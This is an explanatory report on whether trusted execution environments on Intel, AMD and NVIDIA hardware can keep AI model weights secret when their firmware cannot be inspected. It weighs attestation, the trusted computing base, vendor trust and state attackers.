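# Can trusted hardware protect AI model weights if its firmware cannot be inspected?

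## How trusted hardware protects model weights and which firmware it relies on

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. The largest models have between several hundred billion and a few trillion of them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so developers encrypt them in storage and when sending them over a network.

Neither kind of encryption protects the weights during inference, the running of a trained model. To produce an answer, a processor multiplies the user's input by the weights, layer after layer, and it needs their unencrypted values to do so. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data that stays encrypted, would in principle remove this need. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, rules it out for now because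 it is too immature for the scale and speed of inference. The weights therefore have to be in memory in plaintext while the model runs. On an ordinary cloud server, the company that operates the machine can read that memory through the hypervisor, the software that starts and manages customers' virtual machines.

Confidential computing is an attempt to close this gap with hardware. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer with three properties that ordinary memory lacks. The hardware keeps all other software out, including the operating system's kernel. Debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside the TEE. The hardware can also issue a signed report, called an attestation, of which code is running there. A TEE that is a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The two main processor technologies for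 building CVMs are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

Attestation connects the three kinds of encryption by letting the developer release the decryption key only to a particular program in a TEE on a particular kind of chip. With storage and network encryption alone, the developer must at some point give the key to a machine without being able to verify what it is running. RAND, an American research organisation, strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5, the two highest levels on its scale of weight security, which are meant to withstand state attackers. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise RAND's conditions, the TEE must resist physical attack, the key must originate and stay inside it, and someone must have audited the code that runs there. That audit covers the program inside the TEE, but customers have much less access to the firmware that creates the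 TEE.

### From an encrypted file to GPU memory

Suppose a developer wants to run its model in another company's data centre. It encrypts the weights, puts the file in ordinary cloud storage and gives the key to a key management service. It also prepares a virtual machine image containing an operating system and a program that loads and runs models. The image holds no secrets, so the data centre's operator may read it. The developer computes a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and records this hash, called a measurement, as an approved value.

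The server has to boot before the virtual machine can start, and the first closed firmware runs during that boot. On an AMD server, it runs on the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small Arm core on the processor die. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes the boot sequence. The PSP starts before any of the main cores, sets up the routes to memory and wakes one main core, which runs the motherboard vendor's start-up firmware, the UEFI. Because AMD regards the UEFI as untrusted, the PSP checks the configuration after the UEFI has finished. The PSP then initialises SEV-SNP, including a table that records who may access each 4-kilobyte page of memory. The hardware checks this table at every access.

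Intel divides the same work among several pieces of code. The server's BIOS, which Intel also treats as untrusted, installs an update to the processor's microcode, the low-level code that carries out some of the processor's instructions. The update includes a routine named MCHECK, which tests whether the BIOS has configured the platform safely. A chain of two signed loaders then verifies the TDX module and places it in a range of memory that other software cannot reach. In *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*, a nine-month study by Google with Intel's cooperation, Aktas, Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe the module as in effect a second hypervisor between the operator's hypervisor and the protected machines. They also point out that a flaw in MCHECK could compromise everything that loads after it.

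When the CVM starts on Intel, the processor generates a fresh 128-bit key to encrypt the new machine's memory, and the TDX module hashes the initial contents page by page. On AMD, the PSP performs the security-sensitive steps of creating the machine. On both, the operator's hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, so it can deprive the machine of either or switch it off, and neither vendor promises protection against this.

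The machine must then prove what hardware and software it is running. On Intel, the program inside it requests a report from the TDX module and includes data of its own, usually a new public key. Microcode assembles the measurements and firmware version numbers and authenticates them with a code that only the same physical processor can verify. The quoting enclave, a small program that runs in Intel's older TEE technology, SGX, checks this code and signs the report with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel. On AMD, the PSP signs the report.

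The GPU, which does the model's multiplication, is a separate chip and needs its own attestation report. NVIDIA designed the H100 to provide one. The H100's firmware runs on several small processors inside the GPU. It has to report the GPU's state accurately, block access to its debugging features and maintain the GPU's end of an encrypted link to the confidential virtual machine (CVM).

A key service then compares the reports with the approved values. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, work through an example with an encrypted AI model on an Intel TDX virtual machine:

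1. The program in the virtual machine creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and places the public one in its attestation request.
2. Intel's verification service evaluates the signed report and returns a token.
3. The program sends the token to a key broker, which compares its values with a release policy. The policy can demand an approved version of the program, up-to-date TEE firmware and verified hardware.
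4. If everything matches, the broker asks the key management service for the model's key. That service applies a separate policy of its own.
5. The broker encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the private key from the first step can open it, and sends it back.

The operator carries all these messages across its own network but cannot use them. An attacker can still get the weights without attacking a chip. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a developer keeps its key in a cloud provider's key service. Someone who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the release policy, grant themselves access and decrypt the stored weights. That risk is one reason to run the key service itself inside a TEE, which RAND's two highest security levels in effect require.

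Once the program has the key, it decrypts the weights in the CVM's protected memory and must then transfer them to the GPU. In TDX versions 1.0 and 1.5, the virtual machine trusts no device, according to a slide deck from Intel (2024). The program must therefore encrypt the weights again for the GPU and copy them into a shared staging buffer. The GPU fetches them from there and decrypts them into its own memory. TDX Connect, which Intel introduced with version 2.0, can extend the protected environment to devices directly. Either way, the weights end up in plaintext in GPU memory, and from then on their secrecy depends on NVIDIA's firmware as much as on Intel's or AMD's.

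### The formal list of trusted components

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Bartock and colleagues call an element trusted if others rely on it and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. A component is in the TCB because the design leaves the customer no choice but to rely on it, whether or not it is trustworthy.

For TDX, Aktas and colleagues list four trusted components, taken from Intel's design documents: the TDX module with its resident loader, Intel's authenticated code modules, the quoting enclave and the processor hardware. Authenticated code modules are signed pieces of privileged firmware, and the first TDX loader is one of them. "Processor hardware" here includes microcode and MCHECK. For SEV-SNP, Schlüter and colleagues list the hardware, the microcode, the PSP firmware and the virtual machine image. Neither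 list includes the hypervisor or the BIOS or UEFI, and this is the technology's main attraction for a developer who does not want to trust a data centre's staff.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibility among people and companies rather than chips. For example, the platform operator is responsible for availability and correct launching but never receives model keys or decrypted memory. The document also lists the remaining risks: a malicious virtual machine image, vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels (leaks through signals such as timing and power use) and physical attack.

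### Where Intel's Management Engine stands

Arguments about closed firmware often cite Intel's Management Engine (ME, also known as CSME), a small computer inside the chipset with its own processor, memory and operating system. Intel's own descriptions of its role differ. *Intel® Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel® CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the system's root of trust for Intel components. Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow*, a page from a guide to a different technology, more broadly calls CSME firmware the root of trust for the TCB of Intel-based systems in general. Taken alone, these descriptions suggest that the ME is the foundation of trust for TDX.

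Intel's documents on TDX do not list the Management Engine (ME) as part of the trusted computing base. Intel's TDX white paper presents TDX as a way to exclude the cloud platform's firmware, software, devices and operators from that base. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, a table of security fixes that runs to February 2026, sorts the fixes into microcode, authenticated code modules, the TDX module and SGX enclaves, with no category for the ME. Aktas and colleagues find firmware versions for the microcode, the loader and the TDX module in a TDX attestation report.

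So the ME is formally outside the TDX trusted computing base (TCB), although this is inferred from the fact that neither the list nor the white paper mentions it by name. In Intel's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux* Guest Kernel Security Specification*, Kleen and Reshetova count "the Intel platform" as part of the TCB. That phrase could include the chipset, but the more specific lists deserve more weight.

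The ME can still matter indirectly. According to Gehler and colleagues, it initialises the chipset, manages debugging there, and authenticates and loads firmware for other engines in the chipset and the main processor, including the power-management controller. Their paper covers desktop and laptop generations, although servers also contain the engine. PT SWARM's *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, by an outside hardware researcher, states that the ME has unrestricted access to memory. To guard against such access, TDX encrypts the protected machine's memory, and the processor is designed to abort requests from devices that try to use the machine's key.

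The risk from control over power is harder to dismiss. Aktas and colleagues warned that a server's baseboard management controller, a separate chip that can regulate the power supply, might briefly disturb that supply and make the processor skip a security check in MCHECK or a loader. They did not test this idea or apply it to the ME. But the ME loads the power-management firmware, so the same concern applies to it by analogy. A customer could not use attestation to settle the question, because the attestation report does not include the ME version.

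### Degrees of auditability

Outsiders can inspect some of this firmware more fully than the rest, though people often call all of it "unauditable". The most open firmware has published source code, but a customer still has to know that the vendor compiled the binary only from that source. The cleanest way to check is a reproducible build, in which a second party compiles the same source and gets an identical file. Some vendors show source only to chosen reviewers under contract. Where source is unavailable, outsiders may still have a readable binary, which they can reverse-engineer slowly and with some guesswork. If the binary is encrypted, they cannot do this. Code fixed in silicon is not delivered as a file, and no update can replace it.

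The TDX module has become more open to inspection. Google's reviewers read its source in 2022 by arrangement with Intel, which later made it public. Intel now maintains the *tdx-module* repository expressly so that users can review the code and reproduce the official binary, and it publishes the TDX loader on similar terms. There is a lot of code to review, as version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to the module.

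MCHECK is still almost as closed to outside reviewers as it was in 2023, when Aktas and colleagues reported that Intel delivered it encrypted, inside the microcode update, and that its source was not available for review. Google ran a second review in 2025, again with Intel's help. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, still had no MCHECK source and described the operation as "undocumented, closed source, and complex". An ordinary developer can expect no more access than these engineers, who worked for one of Intel's largest customers and alongside Intel's own staff.

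Schlüter and colleagues turned to AMD after giving up on analysing Intel's check of the processor's internal interconnect because it was proprietary and undocumented. For AMD, they had documentation, an open reference implementation and binaries they could analyse. The open implementation is openSIL, AMD's planned replacement for the closed start-up code that it supplies to motherboard makers. But openSIL is part of the UEFI, which SEV-SNP customers already did not have to trust, and it leaves out some key steps such as memory initialisation. Customers do have to trust the PSP firmware, which they receive as a binary signed by AMD. In 2023, AMD published source code for the SEV part of that firmware for one generation of server processors.

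NVIDIA says the parties to a deployment usually do not need unrestricted review of each other's source code and can instead agree on signed files, measurements and a release policy. It says high-assurance deployments may need source review, third-party audit or evidence of reproducible builds. The guidance gives customers no way to review the GPU's firmware, whose source NVIDIA withholds.

| Component | Job in protecting the weights | What outsiders can inspect in 2026 |
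|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX module and loaders | Create and isolate the virtual machine | Published source with instructions for reproducing the binary |
| Intel microcode, including MCHECK | Checks the platform's configuration, seals reports | Encrypted binary; no source for Google's reviewers |
| AMD PSP firmware | Sets up SEV-SNP, signs reports | Signed binary; source of the SEV part for one generation |
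| NVIDIA GPU firmware | Guards plaintext weights in GPU memory, reports the GPU's state | Signed binaries without source |
| Intel ME firmware | Indirect only; outside the TDX trusted computing base | Compressed, signed binary |
| Boot ROMs and processor circuits | Start the chain of signature checks | Fixed in silicon |

The last row matters because every chain of signature checks has to start with code that nothing earlier has checked. In the ME, for example, the code that verifies the first piece of firmware is in read-only memory, which Intel cannot patch once it has finalised the chip's design. Any mistake in that code stays for the life of the chip.

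### What an attestation report proves

The developer can use a valid TDX report to confirm that a protected machine is running on a genuine Intel processor with TDX, that the firmware has certain versions, and that the machine booted the expected start-up code and disk contents. The report can also show whether anyone has enabled debugging. This identifies the hardware and software, so the developer can reject a machine if the operator has swapped in a doctored image or is running an old version of the TDX module with a known vulnerability.

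A valid attestation report does not show that the firmware is free of vulnerabilities. The second Google review found five in production releases of the TDX module. One could let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected machine completely, and the other four leaked the module's confidential memory. A server running such a release would still have produced a valid report, because its Intel code was genuine and current. Intel has since fixed all five flaws, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

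How much a developer can learn from an attestation report also depends on the component. For the TDX module, the report includes a hash of the contents. Intel's source reproduces the official binary, so a developer can in principle trace that hash back to code that somebody has read. For microcode, the report gives a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a vulnerability. The number shows that Intel considers the code up to date, but the developer has to trust Intel about everything else in the code.

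The PSP firmware both enforces SEV-SNP and signs the statement that SEV-SNP is in force, so a flaw in how the PSP sets up the protection can also make that statement unreliable. Schlüter and colleagues demonstrated this by corrupting the PSP's initial set-up from the untrusted UEFI, which let them read a victim's memory and forge its attestation report.

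## The case for relying on this protection despite closed firmware

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend confidential computing for model weights, even though they list flaws in GPU firmware and malicious functions that an attacker might plant at the vendor among the risks of their own design. Without confidential computing, a developer has to trust the same chip vendors and also everyone who can gain control of the server.

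### What the experts recommend

The recommendation goes back to RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at the leading AI companies. The experts disagreed about much of what the higher security levels require, but there was "overwhelming agreement" on the need for modern, well-run security infrastructure and confidential computing. RAND called confidential computing "a strategic next step toward improving model weight security", although it considered the technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024. RAND lists it as a requirement of SL4, a level that should stop most standard operations by leading state attackers. SL5 includes everything in SL4 and should also stop most of those attackers' top-priority operations.

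RAND set three conditions, which cover physical protection, keys and audited code. Under the last condition, the code in the trusted execution environment (TEE) may decrypt the weights and run the model, but it may output only the model's answer. RAND noted that the GPUs of the time did not meet the condition on physical protection.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic included these conditions in a 2025 design. They assume that the attacker controls every machine and network outside the TEE, including the server on which it runs. Everyone involved must therefore be able to check the program inside the TEE, so the developer and the data centre's operator should both be able to read its source code and verify that the binary matches, ideally through a reproducible build. If one party alone controls the build, the others lose this assurance. Much of the firmware under the program does not meet this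 standard, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat as a risk that comes with the platform. They advise developers to install patches promptly and, for SL5, to employ experts to search for unknown flaws.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026) sets out an agenda for the whole field. The 14 participants in its expert workshop rated confidential computing the fourth most important priority. It was not among the ten most cost-effective priorities, but that score falls both when a measure is difficult and when others are already working on it. The paper supports confidential computing because weights are exposed while in use, and also for the commercial reason that developers could run their models on hardware they do not own and still control the weights.

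These three endorsements are not independent, because Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs worked on both the 2024 report and the 2026 agenda, and Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, co-wrote the 2025 paper. The agenda discloses that Irregular also sells security assessments to AI developers. Broader expert support for the recommendation comes mainly from RAND's interviews.

### Whom the developer has to trust

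Suppose again that a developer runs its model in a rented data centre. The table compares an ordinary server with one that has TEEs on both the processor and the GPU. It draws on NVIDIA's threat model and the trusted computing bases of TDX and SEV-SNP.

| Person or component | Ordinary server | Server with TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Can read the weights | Can stop the service but should not be able to read the weights |
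| BIOS or UEFI | Can read the weights | Outside the trusted computing base |
| Cloud administrators and support staff | Can read the weights | Cannot read them with normal administrative tools |
| Intruder who takes over the host | Can read the weights | Must also break the TEE or obtain the key |
| Someone with physical access to the machine | Can read the weights | May still succeed, as NVIDIA promises no protection |
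| Processor and GPU vendors | Trusted | Trusted |
| Program that runs the model | Trusted | Trusted, but attestation identifies it |
| Whoever controls the decryption key | Trusted | Trusted |

The argument depends mainly on the vendors' row. A dishonest vendor could build a hidden way of reading memory into an ordinary chip as easily as into one with a TEE. The developer runs that risk with either chip, so closed firmware is no reason to prefer the ordinary server. But the TEE removes the largest group of people from the list.

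The vendor's task does become harder, however, because the firmware now has to withstand attacks by the machine's own operator. A firmware bug that lets the hypervisor read a virtual machine's memory hardly matters on an ordinary server, where the hypervisor can read it anyway, but it defeats the protection of a TEE. If the firmware fails in this way, the developer is roughly as exposed as someone renting an ordinary server.

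That is no loss if the weights would have been on the rented server anyway. But the availability of TEEs can change where developers put their weights. In 2025 NVIDIA announced that customers would be able to run Google's Gemini models in their own data centres, and credited the performance and confidential computing features of its Blackwell chips with making this possible. The US government also wants to export complete AI systems to partner countries. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that local employees or state actors could be an additional threat there. If a developer would otherwise have kept its weights in its home country, the fair comparison is with having no copy abroad, and a TEE failure would leave the developer worse off.

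### Attack costs, vendors' incentives and cryptography

Breaking a TEE usually takes more skill than stealing a password. In RAND's example, the breach of the password management company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years. On an ordinary server, an intruder who starts this way and ends up with an administrator's account can read the weights in memory. With a TEE, that account is not enough unless it also controls key release. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, says the goal is to make reading a TEE from outside "not an economically or logically viable attack".

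This argument is stronger against criminals than against states. According to RAND, flaws in widely used software are hard to find, but once an attacker has found one, each further use can be very cheap. The same Intel, AMD and NVIDIA firmware runs in data centres around the world, so a state could spread the cost of finding a flaw over many targets. The search may be getting cheaper too. Gekker and colleagues report that AI tools are speeding up the discovery of vulnerabilities, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a recent wave of AI-assisted exploits and research aimed at companies that run models for others.

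Vendors would also lose business if customers caught them cheating. A backdoor found in one customer's GPU would give every other customer a reason to distrust the same product, so a vendor is unlikely to plant one for its own benefit. The threat of lost business offers much less protection against honest mistakes, an attacker inside the vendor's systems, or a government that compels the vendor to help. It also deters vendors only if somebody is likely to find the backdoor, which is harder when outsiders cannot read the code.

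Finally, no form of cryptography can yet provide the same protection at the scale of a frontier model. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) found that existing techniques for private inference either reduced answer quality or were several orders of magnitude slower. In its test of inference inside an H100's TEE, the added delay was negligible for large enough models, such as one with 32 billion parameters. The largest models have many times more parameters and need many GPUs, so this result does not establish how much delay a TEE would add for them.

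Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model, also slow inference by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Such proofs establish that a machine carried out a computation correctly, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains, but the machine that produces the proof still has to work with the weights. Even a fast version would therefore not hide the weights from the machine's operator.

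### Who uses TEEs in late 2026

Several large companies now run AI models in TEEs, mostly to protect their users' data. In June 2026, *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced a preview of Google Cloud virtual machines with confidential Blackwell GPUs. It also announced that NVIDIA's older Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, were generally available in Confidential Space, a service in which organisations can analyse pooled data without showing it to one another or to Google.

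The same month, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests too complex for a user's own device, to another company's data centres for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* presents this as an extension of its privacy commitments. The requests run on Google Cloud, on a platform that Apple and Google built together (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). The platform combines Intel TDX with Blackwell GPUs. According to NVIDIA, Apple and Google also built the models together, so hiding the weights from Google can hardly be the main purpose.

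The Canadian developer Cohere followed in September with an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service for running models for businesses. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check whether it leaks data. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the goal is to keep prompts and answers from the infrastructure provider, the model provider and Cohere itself. The service uses Intel Trust Authority to check attestation reports, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. When the service runs on TDX, Intel therefore both makes the processor and checks the reports about it.

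The hardware that protects users' prompts can also protect model weights. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that if the weights are readable only inside the protected system, "exfiltrating them then requires breaking the same protections that secure user queries". Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting prompts and protecting weights as separate aims, however, and a system can achieve one without the other, for instance if the developer keeps a plaintext copy of the weights elsewhere.

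There is less public evidence that TEEs are used specifically to keep frontier weights secret. The clearest commercial case is Gemini running in customers' own data centres, because Google does not own the building. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working on confidential inference on Microsoft's cloud, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on Amazon's, but they call the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. Miller notes OpenAI's November 2026 statement that it was testing private inference.

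Miller also reports that providers using TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens (pieces of text) processed each day through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model providers. Tools made to protect weights are newer still. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a format from the company OPAQUE whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

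Many of the chips that run frontier models lack this protection altogether. In a survey of public documentation from early 2026, elsiejang1 found on-chip confidential computing only in NVIDIA's GPUs:

- **Google's TPUs** have secure boot but no hardware memory encryption on the chip. Google DeepMind had listed TPUs with confidential computing under its highest security level in May 2024, and a Google representative confirmed in October 2025 that they did not yet exist.
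- **Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia** chips benefit from the isolation that Amazon's servers provide, and from attestation before the weights are decrypted. They have no equivalent of NVIDIA's on-chip protection.
- **AMD's Instinct** GPUs can connect to a confidential virtual machine over an encrypted link, but the GPU has no TEE of its own.

Gekker and colleagues count Trainium and AMD's MI300 among the TEE hardware already available. They seem to be using a broad definition, since both chips can be part of a system whose TEE is on the main processor. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a TEE on the NVIDIA machines would not make up for weaker protection on the others.

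### Whether the protection would stop a state

Comparing the two servers shows that a TEE is better than none, but not that it would withstand an attack by a state. RAND never expected a TEE to do that alone. At SL4, it calls for four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, and at SL5 it calls for eight. One SL4 measure is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, for example 5% of the weights' size per year. At that rate, an attacker who had broken the TEE would need 20 years to send out a full, uncompressed copy over the network.

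With such limits in place, a flaw in closed firmware need not expose the weights. But a developer that rents its servers will struggle to impose those limits. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide the isolation SL4 requires, and it rules out any cloud arrangement that does not give the developer's hardware at least its own room. The TEE therefore matters most to developers that rent their servers, because they have the fewest other defences.

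RAND's SL4 list also requires someone to audit the source code of all hardware in use, and closed firmware cannot meet that requirement. RAND described GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap. Two years later, that gap is still open for NVIDIA's GPUs.

RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and proposed a different kind of device for it. A sealed, tamper-resistant module would hold the weights and could run and fine-tune the model, but it would have no means of outputting the weights. The hardware would enforce this limit, so the module's safety would not depend only on checking signed code. RAND knew of no such device. In 2026, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing such a device eighth on their list of top priorities.

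## The case that closed firmware limits the assurance

Even with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a developer has to trust the companies that make the processor and the GPU. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre says that in practice "trust must be placed in the hardware supplier". The case against relying on closed firmware starts from that dependence and concerns both accidental flaws, which the vendor would want to fix, and deliberate flaws, or backdoors, which somebody planted as a hidden way in.

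Researchers have repeatedly found accidental flaws in TEE firmware, such as the five that Google found in Intel's TDX module. Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor in TDX, SEV-SNP or NVIDIA's confidential computing firmware. Arguments about backdoors therefore rest on what the design would allow and who would have a reason to use it.

### Vendors vouch for their own firmware

Intel writes, encrypts and signs the microcode for its processors and assigns its security version number. Intel also announces which number is current and certifies the key that signs the attestation report. If Intel shipped microcode with a backdoor, the server would report the expected number under a genuine signature, and the developer's key service would release the decryption key for the weights. AMD has the same control over its PSP firmware, and so does NVIDIA over its GPUs, whose certificate chain leads back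 to NVIDIA. The check is circular because the developer relies on each vendor to vouch for its own code.

Better verification software does not solve this. *TrustMee* (2026) describes an attestation system in which the evidence comes with the code to verify it. The system still cannot detect a false endorsement from a trusted party that has been compromised. Its designers say this limit affects attestation systems generally.

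The Greek security company CENSUS ran into this problem while testing whether a customer could verify an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU as one system. For *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), its engineers used early-access Google Cloud machines with both chips. Intel's service for checking the two together did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so they wrote their own client and server. The client sent a random number, and the server returned a TDX report containing that number and a hash of a newly made certificate. After checking the report, the client connected to the holder of that certificate, requested the GPU's attestation and had NVIDIA's service confirm it. The client uploaded its workload over the same connection only after these checks passed.

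This worked, and CENSUS concluded that the guarantees "generally operate as intended". Its engineers also rebuilt the quoting enclave, the program that signs TDX reports, from Intel's source code and got the same hash as Intel's official version. But they found several places where a customer had to take a company's word:

- **Intel's keys.** Intel fuses a secret root key into each processor and keeps a copy. Its certification service can therefore derive the private key that vouches for that processor's reports. Intel could alter a report and sign it again, and the certificates would still be valid. CENSUS called this "malicious and unlikely".
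- **The TDX module.** Customers could not reproduce the module's hash from source. Intel has since published what they need to do so.
- **Google's start-up firmware.** The first code to run inside the confidential virtual machine came from Google, which let customers verify the binary but did not publish its source.
- **Intel's checking service.** A customer who accepts the service's verdict without comparing it with the original report is trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found an accidental bug during its tests and reported it to Intel.

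The start-up firmware is a problem because it comes from the cloud operator, the party that the TEE is supposed to exclude. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI in October 2025, no cloud provider's confidential virtual machines let a customer audit every step of the start-up. A cloud provider would need the chip vendors' help to address closed microcode, but it can fix this problem itself by publishing its firmware in a form that customers can rebuild.

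Intel's ability to re-sign reports matters more for model weights than for some other secrets. Allen and colleagues warn that a spy agency working with a manufacturer could obtain valid reports for a fake TEE, though this would not necessarily let the agency read a TEE that was already running. A weight thief would not need to read a running TEE, because the key service gives the key to any machine whose report satisfies its policy.

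*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) offers the best reply to the circularity argument. Its pilot used an H100 TEE on Google Cloud to test a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on another organisation's secret questions. The TEE hid the weights from the evaluators and the questions from Google. Google owned both the weights and the cloud, so the pilot did not test whether a developer could hide weights from the cloud operator.

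Trask and colleagues accept that customers must trust the vendor for closed firmware, but say customers already trust the vendor when they accept its signature on the report. They add that the operator cannot pass off old firmware as new, because the signing key depends on the firmware's security version. The operator also cannot vary the firmware to attack one customer, because every customer gets the same firmware. In their view, an attack would require the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer to collude.

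This reply is more convincing about the operator than about the vendor. An attestation report identifies microcode by version number, so Intel could in principle sign a special build for one data centre and give it the usual number. The vendor and the cloud provider would not have to collude, because a spy who learned of a backdoor from inside the vendor could use it after breaking into the provider's servers, without either company's knowledge. An attacker who finds an accidental flaw could exploit it without the vendor's help.

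Outsiders can avoid this circularity for one component, the quoting enclave, by reading its source and reproducing the binary. If they could do the same for the microcode or the PSP firmware, the argument that closed firmware limits the assurance would be considerably weaker. Finding a forged report that came from a vendor's own certification service would strengthen the argument, but there is no public example.

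### Few known flaws may mean few readers

A vendor's claim that researchers have published few serious flaws in its firmware is more reassuring if they were likely to find such flaws. Suppose a customer initially puts the chance of a serious flaw at 50%. If reviewers had a 90% chance of finding such a flaw, finding none lowers the customer's estimate to about 9%. If they had only a 10% chance, the estimate falls to just about 47%.

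The true detection rate for closed firmware is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. Even Google's reviewers could not read the source of MCHECK, the routine that checks an Intel platform's configuration. ANSSI says trust in the vendors' part of the system relies on the vendors' documentation and researchers' tests. None of the main platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, and the scheme had no profile for this kind of TEE.

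But publishing code does not guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until 2014. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software, points out that auditing and compiling source code takes more expertise than most users have, so they depend on others to do it. Researchers can also find flaws without source code, as Schlüter and colleagues did on AMD's processors.

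The record on accidental flaws is too poor to be very reassuring. ANSSI says that people have regularly circumvented confidential computing's protections in the ten years since they appeared. The argument from missing evidence therefore matters most for individual components with no known flaws. Google's second review of TDX gives that argument some support, because Google found serious flaws in a component it had already reviewed once. Less closely studied firmware might contain similar flaws, although it differs from that component in size and purpose.

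A better test would be to see what experts find when a vendor opens code it has long kept closed. If they quickly found serious old flaws, the earlier absence of reports would have reflected a lack of scrutiny. Closed code elsewhere would look less worrying if a well-funded review found almost nothing.

Backdoors are harder to judge from such a record, since whoever plants one will try to hide it or make it look like a mistake. Open source does not reliably prevent them. In 2024 an attacker added a backdoor to the open-source compression tool xz after spending about two years winning its developers' trust. The engineer Andres Freund found it about five weeks after its release, while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. He could trace the cause partly because he could examine the code. An outsider who noticed something equally odd in a processor with encrypted microcode would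 have much less to examine.

### States that can reach the vendor

RAND defines SL5 by the attackers it must stop. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal as protection against the strongest state attackers, whether they come in over the network, enter the building, or work through staff or suppliers. Such an attacker might compel a chip vendor to help, bribe one of its employees or break into its systems.

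According to ANSSI, the security of confidential computing assumes that nobody has compromised the manufacturer's part of the system. Attacks through the manufacturer or its supply chain are out of scope, including those by attackers with great power to coerce suppliers. Gekker and colleagues likewise say that current trusted execution environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

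The evidence on legal compulsion is weaker than some accounts suggest. Techzine's *Europe's sovereign cloud has a blind spot* states that a 2024 US law explicitly brought hardware manufacturers within Section 702, a surveillance power, so that agencies could secretly compel Intel and AMD to cooperate. The definition published by govinfo, the US government's document service, covers "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that may carry communications, but does not name chip makers. The Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute, argued that the wording could on its face cover almost any US business, which would include chip makers. But Section 702 was a power to collect foreigners' communications, and it is unclear whether it could have forced a company to alter its firmware.

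That power has also lapsed. Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, although existing orders remain in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The surveillance court reportedly approved one year of activity in March. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats were pushing in November to restore the power.

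A US developer that fears a foreign government has more reason to worry about bribery and hacking than about legal orders, because those require no legal power over the vendor. All customers run the same firmware, so a single hidden flaw could expose them all. Buying the processor from Intel and the GPU from NVIDIA does not help, because both chips handle the weights in plaintext and an attacker needs to compromise only one of the two companies. Attestation does not address the risk of a compromised vendor. IFP, an American think tank, addresses it in a proposal for reaching SL5, which calls for mapping the AI hardware supply chain and considering lists of trusted suppliers.

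The security researcher Aurélien Francillon replies in Techzine's article that a firmware backdoor is useless to an attacker who cannot get past the data centre's separated networks and monitoring. The computer scientist John Goodacre responds that Intel's Management Engine (ME) shares the server's network address, so a firewall cannot distinguish its traffic from the server's. He expects states to get through these defences.

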